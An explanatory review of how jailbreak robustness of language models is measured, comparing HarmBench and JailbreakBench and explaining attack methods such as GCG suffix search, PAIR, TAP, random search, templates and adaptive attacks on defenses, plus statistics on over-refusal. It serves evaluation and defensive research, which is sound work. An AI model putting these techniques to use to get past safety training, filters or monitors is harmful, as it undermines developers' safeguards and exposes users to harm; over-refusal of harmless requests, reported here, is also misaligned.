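# Measuring jailbreak robustness across language model families and sizes

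## What is a jailbreak, and what does an attack success rate measure?

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers test a model's resistance by sending it many such prompts and reporting the percentage that work, called the attack success rate (ASR). They use the ASR to compare models, attacks, or the same model before and after a change in its training. Two public benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, supply fixed lists of harmful tasks and fixed scoring rules for such comparisons.

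### From pretraining to refusal

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This objective does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so a model trained on both recipes and malware can continue either one.

The developer then gives the model safety training, either on harmful requests paired with suitable replies or on ratings of the model's own replies, until it is likely to decline harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the outcome a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Adversarial training is a variant that uses attack prompts, often generated against the model while it trains. These methods change which reply is most probable, but they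 do not necessarily erase what the model learned earlier. An attacker looks for wording that makes the unwanted reply probable again.

The internal numbers are called parameters, and a model's "size" usually means how many it has. Developers often release a model family, which is several sizes at once with similar data and training. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, size varies while most other things stay roughly fixed, but nearly everything varies across families. Evidence about size comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. For example, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, and the sizes of all five closed ones were undisclosed.

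### What the attacker looks for, and with what access

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's problem compactly. Given a target model, a harmful goal G and a judge, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(model(P), G) = True.

The prompt P can be any string of tokens, readable or not. The judge decides whether the reply fulfils the goal G, and may be a trained classifier, another language model following instructions, or a person. It compares the reply with G, not P, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an attack can change the wording or form of a request so much that the prompt is no longer a usable statement of what the attacker wanted.

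The definition does not require that the plain request would have failed. Models sometimes comply without any attack, so a success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests twice, once as written and once wrapped in known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Treating the full 18.65% as the effect of the attacks would more than double their measured effect.

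Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attack uses the target's weights and gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attack only sends prompts and reads replies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) places gray-box attacks between the two, with access to some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but not to the weights. Someone who holds the weights can also edit them or alter the model's internal activity as it runs. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) counts these methods as white-box jailbreak attacks too, which is a wider use of "jailbreak" than one limited to prompts.

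A transfer attack avoids the access problem because the attacker optimizes a prompt on one model, typically one with downloadable weights, and then sends it unchanged to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack direct if the attacker used the target itself to construct the prompt, and a transfer if the attacker used any other system.

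### The main kinds of attack

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard white-box method. It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request that makes compliance more likely. If t is the opening of a compliant reply and x is the whole prompt, GCG tries to minimize −log f(t | x), where f(t | x) is the probability the model gives to t after x. It repeatedly uses gradients to pick promising token replacements in the suffix and tests a batch of them. The resulting suffixes often look like gibberish, and finding them takes a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center chip, to produce one prompt against a model of 7 billion parameters. Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which took about 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens.

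PAIR and TAP search for prompts that a person could have written. In both, one language model, the attacker, drafts a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt in response. PAIR runs several of these revision sequences in parallel. TAP branches each draft into variants and uses an evaluator model to prune the weak ones, a cycle that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes as branch, evaluate, prune. Both methods need only black-box access and relatively few queries. In the 2024 JailbreakBench tests, PAIR averaged 34 queries against Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, and 88 against Llama 2. The Llama 2 average is close to the limit of 90 queries, as one would expect if almost every search ran to the end and failed.

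Random search does not use gradients. It makes random changes to part of a prompt and keeps those that raise the probability of a compliant opening, so it needs the token probabilities but not the weights. The version in JailbreakBench averaged 2 queries on Vicuna, 25 on Llama 2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4. These counts somewhat understate the queries required, because the search began from a hand-tuned template and a precomputed suffix, and Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to prepare either.

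A fixed template requires no search at the time of use. The attacker inserts each new request into a prewritten framing, such as a fictional persona. Each attempt takes almost no resources, but the method has little flexibility. In the same 2024 tests, one popular template succeeded on 90% of behaviors against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had patched its models against that template because it was so well known.

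In a multi-turn attack, the attacker searches for a whole conversation that jailbreaks the model, rather than a single prompt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, reports that some of these attacks spread the harmful intent over messages that each look innocent, while others escalate a little with every turn. They work through an ordinary chat window, but the attacker has to sustain a long dialogue and react to each reply. Many benchmarks cannot measure these attacks. Maple and colleagues, for example, test one prompt and one reply at a time and exclude longer exchanges by design.

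### The attack success rate

For a single behavior, meaning one specified harmful task, Mazeika and colleagues define the rate as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here y is the behavior. The attack method generates N test cases, x_1 to x_N, each a prompt meant to elicit y. The target model is f, and f(x_i) is its reply to the i-th prompt. The judge c returns 1 if the reply counts as performing y and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of successes, and dividing it by N gives the share of attempts that succeed. Averaging this share over all behaviors gives a score for one attack against one model.

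HarmBench runs the target model with greedy decoding, which means the model always chooses its most probable next token. The same prompt then yields the same reply every time, so a second attempt adds information only if the prompt is different. Chat products commonly pick tokens with some randomness, so a prompt can fail four times and succeed on the fifth. It then matters whether the attack success rate is a percentage of prompts or of attempts.

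Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a tester picks ten behaviors and makes five attempts at each.

| Behavior | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five attempts, model A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes in five attempts, model B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B each complied in 10 of 50 attempts, so both have an ASR of 20% per attempt. Model A complied at least once on six of the ten behaviors, which gives it an ASR of 60% per behavior. Model B's failures were concentrated in two behaviors, so its ASR per behavior is only 20%, and A looks three times as vulnerable as B by this measure.

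Published scores often report the fraction of goals achieved rather than the fraction of attacks that worked, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" misleading. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the common version as the share of goals for which at least one of up to K replies passes the judge. They also show how fast K can inflate this score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, going from one attempt to 90 raises that chance from 1% to about 60% without any change in the model. Real attacks depart from this formula because methods like PAIR use each failure to refine the next attempt, and some behaviors are harder to elicit than others.

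The rate per attempt is a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, and the rate per behavior is closer to how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Because the two rates measure different things, comparing them in a table can mislead readers.

### Willingness, ability and filters

Even when the counting method is settled, a success rate can mix three properties of the system being tested. The first is the model's willingness to go along with the request, and the second is its ability to do the task once it has agreed. The third is outside the model, because sometimes a separate filter added by the developer stops the attack.

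HarmBench tries to measure a model's willingness to comply separately from its ability. Its judge counts a reply as a success if the model performed the harmful behavior or clearly tried to, so malicious code that would not run still counts. This choice affects comparisons between model sizes. If a small and a large model each agree to 30 of 100 harmful requests, but the small one answers 10 correctly and the large one 25, a judge that counts attempts gives both a success rate of 30%. A judge that requires correct answers gives 10% and 25%, which makes the larger model appear less robust even though both refused equally often. A similar pattern appeared in HarmBench's copyright behaviors, where attempts do not count and the reply must contain the protected text. The success rate on those behaviors rose in the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that the smaller ones could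 not reproduce the text.

Filters also complicate attack success rates, because they can lower the rate without making the model itself more likely to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defenses, which change the model and include safety training, from system-level defenses, which add safeguards outside the model. An input filter screens the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. In the 2024 JailbreakBench tests, PAIR succeeded on 69% of behaviors against Vicuna with no added defense. The same prompts succeeded on 0% when Chao and colleagues put the unchanged model behind Erase-and-Check, a filter that deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains.

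That 0% may also overstate the filter's protection, because the prompts came from attacks on the undefended model and nobody had adjusted them to get past the filter. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned for the model or defense being tested, might do better, so Chao and colleagues treat results from reused prompts as a lower bound on the worst case. Users can run a model with downloadable weights without any filter, so the bare model's score is the relevant one. Someone testing a commercial service often sees only the combined output of the model and filter, and cannot tell which of them produced a refusal.

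### Why refusing everything scores perfectly

A program that answered every message with the same apology would be useless, but it would have an ASR of 0% against any attack because the judge would score every reply 0. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". They recommend reading robustness scores alongside measures of capability. In their own tests, three of the five larger models produced fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. This could be real robustness, but the models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or have learned to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it contains.

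A model can have a low attack success rate and still refuse many harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviors with a harmless request on the same topic. The PAIR attack had not succeeded once against Llama 2, but in 2024 the model refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. JailbreakBench flags a model or defense only when it refuses more than 90% of them, so Llama 2 passes.

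## How do HarmBench and JailbreakBench produce their scores, and why do they disagree?

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both test the GCG attack on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The attack succeeded on 34.5% of HarmBench's standard behaviors and 3% of JailbreakBench's behaviors. For Vicuna 13B, the success rates are much closer, at 87% on HarmBench and 80% on JailbreakBench. Vicuna therefore looks about 2.5 times as vulnerable as Llama 2 on HarmBench and about 27 times as vulnerable on JailbreakBench. The benchmarks may disagree because of differences in how the behaviors were chosen, the attacks were run and the replies were scored.

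### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks, so the papers' results could not be compared. They built HarmBench to replace these with a single setup.

To create its behaviors, HarmBench first used GPT-4 to merge the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several researchers then wrote tasks by hand that would break a law or a widely held norm. They tried to remove tasks that many people have an innocent reason to request. Encryption functions, for example, are useful to ransomware authors but also to ordinary security developers, so a model that writes them has not clearly failed.

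HarmBench has 510 behaviors, of which 110 come with an image and 400 are text only. Of the text behaviors, 200 are "standard" ones, which are short, self-contained requests like those in older collections, 100 ask for the text of copyrighted books or song lyrics, and 100 are "contextual" ones, which come with background material that the request refers to. The contextual behaviors are meant to be tasks for which a search engine is little help. One of the researchers spent up to ten minutes on Google for each of 20 randomly chosen behaviors, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench, a collection published with GCG in 2023, and for none of the contextual ones.

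This mix has a large effect on the overall score, as GCG's success rates show.

| Target model | Standard (200) | Contextual (100) | Copyright (100) | All text behaviors (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 58.0% | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87.0% | 88.0% | 6.0% | 67.0% |

Vicuna's HarmBench score is 87% on the standard behaviors, but the copyright behaviors bring its overall score down to 67% (lower is better). Vicuna did slightly better on JailbreakBench, at 80%, than on HarmBench's standard behaviors, which are the most similar to JailbreakBench's. Using the overall HarmBench score would make Vicuna appear to have done worse on JailbreakBench, so the comparisons below use the standard behaviors only.

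The target model answers each attack prompt with up to 512 tokens, using greedy decoding. For most behaviors, the judge is a Llama 2 13B model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. For copyright behaviors, a program checks the reply for fragments of the protected text.

The judge's instructions are fairly generous to the attacker. A reply counts as a successful jailbreak even if it tries to carry out the harmful behavior and fails, or attaches a warning to the harmful content. Vague or very short replies don't count, nor do replies that only discuss the behavior. If the task is to write code, the reply has to contain some.

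Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models, though not in every combination. GCG needs gradients, so they tested the nine closed models only with black-box and transfer attacks. They could not switch off the filters on the Claude and Gemini services, so the scores for these models include the filters' effect. Several attacks originally used a closed model to write or grade prompts. To save money, they replaced it with Mixtral, an open-weight model, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks.

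They also divided the behaviors into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers may tune attacks or defenses on the first set but not on the second. HarmBench provides a separate validation judge for attacks that check their own progress, because the developers of PAIR and TAP had used the same judge inside the attack and for the final grade. An attack that uses the grading judge this way can raise its score without getting better at producing harmful replies.

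Comparing the validation and test sets also shows roughly how much a score depends on which behaviors are sampled. GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 43.9% of the standard validation behaviors and 32.1% of the standard test behaviors. The validation set has only about 40 standard behaviors, so a handful of successes is enough to account for the difference.

### The effect of reply length

Many earlier papers used string matching as the judge, counting a reply as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Under this rule, letting the model write more can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, because each additional sentence is another chance for a listed phrase to appear. Suppose a model starts to comply and then refuses in its third paragraph. The attack counts as a success if the tester stops the model after one paragraph and as a failure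 if the tester lets it continue.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percentage points when replies were scored by string matching. Earlier papers used different limits, so a 30-point difference between two of them might reflect only where the testers cut off the replies. HarmBench therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens and used a judge that is less sensitive to length.

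Reply length affects string matching differently from a judge that looks for harmful content. With such a judge, a longer reply can help the attacker, because a model that begins with a long preamble has more room to get to the harmful content. HarmBench and JailbreakBench don't use string matching for their main scores, so the 30-point figure does not carry over directly to a comparison between them.

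Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers have not settled on a standard response length. Some fix the number of tokens the model writes, and others fix the number the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues would prefer to let the model finish its reply, since that is what happens when people use a chatbot.

### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. It also has harmless requests for checking over-refusal. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the harmful behaviors, took 18 from AdvBench, and took 27 from HarmBench or from a 2023 competition whose behaviors HarmBench later included.

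The four target models are Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version). They answer with greedy decoding, as in HarmBench, but by default they stop after 150 tokens, roughly 110 English words. The judge is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight instruction-following model. It should mark a reply as unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request and gives specific details. A reply that agrees to help but provides nothing of substance does not count.

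The biggest design difference is in the attacks. HarmBench runs a fixed set of attacks on many models, which makes the models easier to compare. Chao and colleagues deliberately left the attacks open in JailbreakBench, because a good attack on one defense may be quite different from a good attack on another. Anyone can submit an attack's prompts, along with its settings and the access it needed. The settings are unrestricted, so an adversarial suffix can be any length. Attackers may not write the beginning of the model's reply or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

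Submitters to the public leaderboard also may not use the benchmark's judge while developing an attack. The organizers may check the replies by hand and flag entries with many false successes. They encourage submitters to include prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2 so that entries have some models in common.

JailbreakBench stores the prompts, replies and verdicts for each entry, which other researchers can download and score again. HarmBench's prompts are public too, in *HarmBench Results* (2024), a 10.4-gigabyte archive from that February, although a small fraction of its test cases had not finished generating at the time.

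Chao and colleagues published results for four attacks. The figures are percentages of the 100 behaviors.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Fixed template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

GCG could not run directly on the two GPT models, so their scores come from transfer attacks that reuse the suffixes found on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success on GPT models dropped to around 5% after they released their prompts, probably because OpenAI had patched the models, although the GPT-3.5 entry in their table is still 47%. The developer of a closed model can change it at any time, so these scores describe the models as they were on June 5, 2024. Results for models with downloadable weights are much easier to reproduce. Running Vicuna through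 a cloud service instead of locally changed its scores by at most three points.

The random search attack succeeded on 90% of behaviors against Llama 2, about the same as against Vicuna, even though the first three rows suggest that Llama 2 is close to immune. This result also helps show why the two benchmarks disagree about GCG.

### Why GCG scores 34.5% on one benchmark and 3% on the other

The relevant settings are as follows.

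| Setting | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors compared | 200 standard | 100 |
| Reply length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B with instructions |
| Counts as success | A clear attempt | Specific harmful content |
| System prompt for Llama 2 | Not stated in the paper | Safety instructions |
| GCG settings | Not stated in the paper | 500 steps, 512 candidates per step |

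Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the two Llama 2 scores. GCG succeeded 69 times out of 200 on HarmBench and 3 times out of 100 on JailbreakBench, a difference of about six standard errors in a two-proportion test. For Vicuna the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the two benchmarks may not disagree about Vicuna at all. An explanation has to account for why GCG did so much worse against Llama 2 on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench, but about equally well against Vicuna on both.

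Chao and colleagues' GCG scores were lower than earlier published ones. They thought this was mainly because their behaviors were harder and their judge was more conservative.

JailbreakBench's own results count against the first reason, at least for Llama 2. GCG succeeded on 2% of the new behaviors, 6% of those from AdvBench and 4% of those from HarmBench and its predecessor, which is one success in each group. If the 27 borrowed behaviors in the last group had been as easy as HarmBench's standard ones, GCG should have succeeded on about nine of them. The 27 are not a random sample of HarmBench, but only a very odd selection would explain one success instead of nine. The new behaviors were not harder for GCG on Vicuna either, where it succeeded on 80% of them and 78% of the borrowed ones.

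The choice of judge is a more plausible explanation. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results with three judges. Llama 2 7B scored 34% with string matching, 4% with a fine-tuned classifier and 18% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing each reply was. Changing the judge can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the benchmarks. However, Vicuna 7B scored 90%, 36% and 34% with the same judges. Replacing string matching with either of the other judges lowered Vicuna's score by more than 50 points, but its score fell only seven points between HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

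A judge could still score the two models differently if their replies differed. Perhaps Llama 2 tended to drift into generalities after GCG got it to start complying, and HarmBench's judge counted those replies as attempts while JailbreakBench's judge did not. Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between two common judges, one of them HarmBench's, varied by up to 24 points from model to model. The judge therefore probably contributes to the disagreement, but it is unknown how much.

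JailbreakBench's limit of 150 tokens per reply also leaves less room for the specific details its judge requires, which would matter more for a model that is slow to get to the point. But random search succeeded on 90% of behaviors against Llama 2 with the same length limit, judge and system prompt, so none of these settings prevents Llama 2 from producing a reply that counts as a success. If these settings explain GCG's low score, the reason must be something specific to GCG's prompts or the replies they produce.

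The system prompt is one of the few differences likely to affect Llama 2 but not Vicuna. JailbreakBench gives Llama 2 Meta's original system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and gives Vicuna a neutral one that describes a helpful and polite assistant. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction (2024)* found, with a different attack, that including the default system prompt substantially lowered HarmBench success rates for Llama 2 but had little effect on Qwen, another model family. If Mazeika and colleagues left out Meta's prompt, that could explain much of the gap, but they do not say in their paper whether they did.

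A system prompt doesn't always protect a model, though. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 77% of prompts with the system prompt and 47% without it.

Finally, the attack itself can differ: two research groups can both report running GCG but have used rather different programs. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG scores for Llama 2 7B on AdvBench ranging from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread to randomness in the method. Randomness probably contributes, but small differences in the code can also matter a great deal.

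Beyer and colleagues point out that Llama 2 starts every reply with a whitespace token that is invisible in the finished text. If the programmer leaves this token out of the opening that GCG targets, such as "Sure, here is", the search has to work against the model's strong tendency to produce it. On the first 100 HarmBench prompts, without a system prompt, GCG succeeded 91% of the time when the target included the token and 63% when it did not. Both figures are higher than HarmBench's partly because Beyer and colleagues counted a behavior as broken if the suffix worked at any step of the search.

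They also found that HarmBench's code often failed to exclude special tokens and other sequences that a user could not type. An attack that is allowed to use such sequences has an unrealistic advantage, though it may be small. In their tests on Llama 3.1, a stricter filter changed GCG's score by only one point compared with the filter in another widely used version of the code.

A coding problem would probably reduce GCG's success more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, which GCG breaks so easily that a somewhat weaker version might do almost as well. That fits the pattern, but neither benchmark's paper contains enough detail to confirm it.

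On this evidence, harder behaviors explain little of the gap. The judge and the shorter replies probably explain some of it, and the system prompt and the implementation of GCG are the best candidates for the rest. Both sets of prompts are public, so researchers should be able to learn more without running GCG again. They could take HarmBench's suffixes for Llama 2 and change the system prompt, the reply length and the judge one at a time to see which changes lower the score.

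JailbreakBench is not simply the stricter of the two benchmarks, either. PAIR shows a different pattern from GCG.

| PAIR against | HarmBench, standard behaviors | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.5% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 59.0% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 41.0% | 71% |

PAIR, like GCG, did worse against Llama 2 on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench, but it did 30 points better against the same version of GPT-3.5. A strict judge and a short reply cannot explain that increase. The attack may have been stronger on JailbreakBench, since Chao and colleagues let PAIR run 30 parallel searches with up to three rounds each. Mazeika and colleagues' version may have been weaker because of the substitute helper models. In their tests, plain requests with no attack already succeeded on 35% of behaviors against this version of GPT-3.5, so PAIR added only six points.

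Llama 2 7B resists GCG and PAIR better than Vicuna 13B does in all of these tests, but the size of the gap varies. A HarmBench score for one model is therefore not directly comparable to a JailbreakBench score for another.

### Upkeep and current use

No successor to HarmBench appears to be planned. *Expanding HarmBench*, a March 2025 forum post, reports that a contact at the Center for AI Safety, which hosts the benchmark's code, told the researchers that no follow-up was planned. The contact was happy for the researchers to extend the benchmark, and the researchers hoped to test newer models with it.

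Researchers still use parts of HarmBench. The Hugging Face page for its judges, *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, shows a count of 13,500 next to the main judge, apparently for downloads. In a 2026 conference paper, Beyer and colleagues used HarmBench's 300 non-copyright text behaviors to compare judges on more than five million replies, but they used their own versions of the attacks and their own settings. A paper that reports results "on HarmBench" may have borrowed only the list of behaviors, so its scores may not be comparable with those from 2024.

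Beyer and colleagues argue that people who invent new attacks tend to write their own code because shared toolboxes can be inflexible and unreliable, and take time to learn. Another reason they give is that researchers get little academic credit for maintaining a toolbox, so nobody can be sure it will still work in a few years.

Chao and colleagues host JailbreakBench's leaderboard and data on free services, and they expected other researchers to supply most of the new attacks and defenses. Adoption was quick at first, and Google was among the early users, with its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. More recently, a benchmark database at Stanford has published replies and verdicts from JailbreakBench. It lists the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that scores are too close to the limit to distinguish what is being compared.

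The database entry does not explain this label, but the 2024 results suggest one reason for it. Random search already succeeded on 78% to 93% of behaviors for all four target models. A better attack could improve on that only slightly, and with 100 behaviors a slight improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. A score of 50%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. The results are also little help in comparing current models, because the original four are now old. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a newer alternative, which estimates how much it would cost to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

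Both benchmarks are less repetitive than earlier collections. Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench after merging requests for essentially the same thing, so a model that had learned to refuse one popular request could get credit for it many times. Chao and colleagues made sure that the 100 behaviors in JailbreakBench were all different. But the two benchmarks share the 27 behaviors that JailbreakBench borrowed, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence.

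Leakage into training data is harder to prevent. Developers can easily use public behaviors and prompts for safety training, and Chao and colleagues recommend their stored prompts for that purpose. A model trained on them may do well on the benchmark but be less resistant to other requests. To prevent this, developers would have to follow HarmBench's rule against tuning on the test set and also keep the test behaviors out of any data they collect from the web.

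Beyer and colleagues found signs that something like this had happened with HarmBench's target openings, the phrases that GCG tries to make the model produce. Nearly all of them begin with "Sure, here". The researchers asked several models for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to a reply with this kind of opening. Many models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, even though the request was harmless. They had probably learned to avoid the phrase itself. Such a model will do well against GCG with the standard targets, but an attacker may have more success with a different opening, or with a method like PAIR that relies less on the opening. To limit this problem, Beyer and colleagues propose using separate data for training and evaluation and releasing new test behaviors regularly, for example every quarter.

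## How much does the score depend on the attacks chosen and the attacker's budget?

A model trained to resist one kind of attack will look robust on any benchmark that relies heavily on that kind. For example, in HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, against GCG suffixes and tested it alongside other models with 16 methods, one of which is the plain request. The table gives attack success rates over HarmBench's 400 text behaviors for R2D2 and Vicuna 13B. AutoDAN evolves new prompts from handwritten jailbreaks, and in stochastic few-shot a language model writes new prompts after seeing earlier ones that came close to working.

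| Method | R2D2 | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.5% | 67.0% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 65.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| PAIR | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| TAP | 60.8% | 54.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 43.5% | 32.3% |
| Mean of all 16 | 18.9% | 39.6% |
| Highest of all 16 | 60.8% | 67.0% |

R2D2 looks about twice as robust as Vicuna when results are averaged across attacks. The two are only six points apart when each model is scored on the strongest attack against it, and with 400 behaviors some of that gap could be chance. R2D2 did worse than Vicuna under PAIR, TAP, stochastic few-shot and an attack that rewords requests persuasively. The half-point difference for PAIR is too small to distinguish from chance, but the 11-point difference for stochastic few-shot is more than three standard errors.

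### Mean, maximum or one attack at a time

A model's mean attack success rate depends on how many similar attacks are included. Seven of the 16 methods optimize an adversarial suffix, including GCG and two variants. Their average success rate was 2.7% against R2D2 and 38.5% against Vicuna, while the other nine methods averaged 31.4% and 40.5%. Counting the seven suffix methods as one would raise R2D2's mean from 18.9% to 28.6% and leave Vicuna's at about 40%.

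Missing results can reverse a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues could run only eight of the methods on OpenAI's models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo has a mean of 23.4% over those eight, which looks worse than R2D2's overall mean of 18.9%. But R2D2's mean over the same eight methods is 27.8%, so GPT-4 Turbo is more robust. The eight missing methods include six of the suffix attacks that R2D2 resists well.

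A mean is a reasonable summary if the list resembles the attacks a model will face, in roughly the right proportions. A company could estimate these proportions from its logs and weight the attacks accordingly. HarmBench's list consists of published research methods, so its unweighted mean is a poor guide to how often a deployed model would fail.

The maximum is better for questions about a determined attacker, who will look for a method that works and drop the rest. It can rank models quite differently than the mean does. Qwen 7B's mean of 34.0% is far above R2D2's, but its maximum of 59.2% is slightly below R2D2's 60.8%. The maxima differ by only about six behaviors, so it is safer to call this a tie than a win for Qwen.

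The maximum success rate across attacks comes from a single attack's result. It can only stay the same or rise as testers add more attacks, so they should use the same list for every model. The maximum can also understate what an attacker could do by using different methods for different behaviors. If PAIR and TAP each succeed on half the behaviors, the maximum is 50%, but an attacker who tries both could succeed on anything from 50% to 100%, depending on how much the two halves overlap. Calculating the combined rate requires the results for each behavior, not just each attack's success rate.

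A separate score for each attack is the most informative way to compare training methods. R2D2's results suggest that training against GCG protects a model much better against optimized suffixes than against prompts written by another language model. A mean or maximum across attacks would not show this difference. The success of a single attack varies just as much across models. AutoDAN succeeded 75% of the time against Zephyr, an open model whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful replies, and 0.5% of the time against Llama 2 7B.

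### Attacks tuned to the target

A low maximum may only mean that the test left out an effective attack. Without the tuned random search, Llama 2 7B's maximum in JailbreakBench would have been 3% instead of 90%. Chao and colleagues also found that random search used about 20,000 tokens per behavior, compared with 17 million for GCG, not counting the preparation.

Defenses can be just as specific to one attack. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The filter easily catches GCG's gibberish suffixes, and it cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 80% to 3%. But PAIR stayed at 69% and the fixed template at 90%, while random search fell one point to 88%. A developer who tested the filter only with GCG would have concluded that it worked very well. The tests again reused prompts, so these success rates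 are only lower bounds.

Researchers had already run into this problem with image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defenses, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. The researchers found that no single strategy would have worked against all 13, which suggests that running a fixed list of attacks cannot replace studying each defense closely.

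Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found much the same for language models. They tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email), tuning four general approaches: gradient-based search, random search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero.

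One of the 12 was Circuit Breakers, a defense that changes the model itself to resist jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 100% of the time on HarmBench. Another was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Some defenses held up slightly better. For example, the search defeated PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, 71% of the time.

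Nasr and colleagues blame the original low scores on small, fixed test sets and weak attacks. Developers often use known attacks when they design or train a defense, so the defense may do well on similar attacks without resisting new ones. An attacker can study the defense first and then choose what to try. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try as hard as possible to break their own defenses, and they point out that even failing to break a defense would not prove it robust.

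Their results are strong evidence that the original claims were wrong, but they do not measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. For example, the search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score as feedback, which a real service might not reveal. Success can also depend on how much the attacker knows about the defense. Their search defeated MELON, a defense that compares two runs of the same model, 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full details of its design.

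Human testers still outperformed the automated search. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the testers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario presumably counted as broken if any tester succeeded, so the 100% reflects the number of testers as well as their skill.

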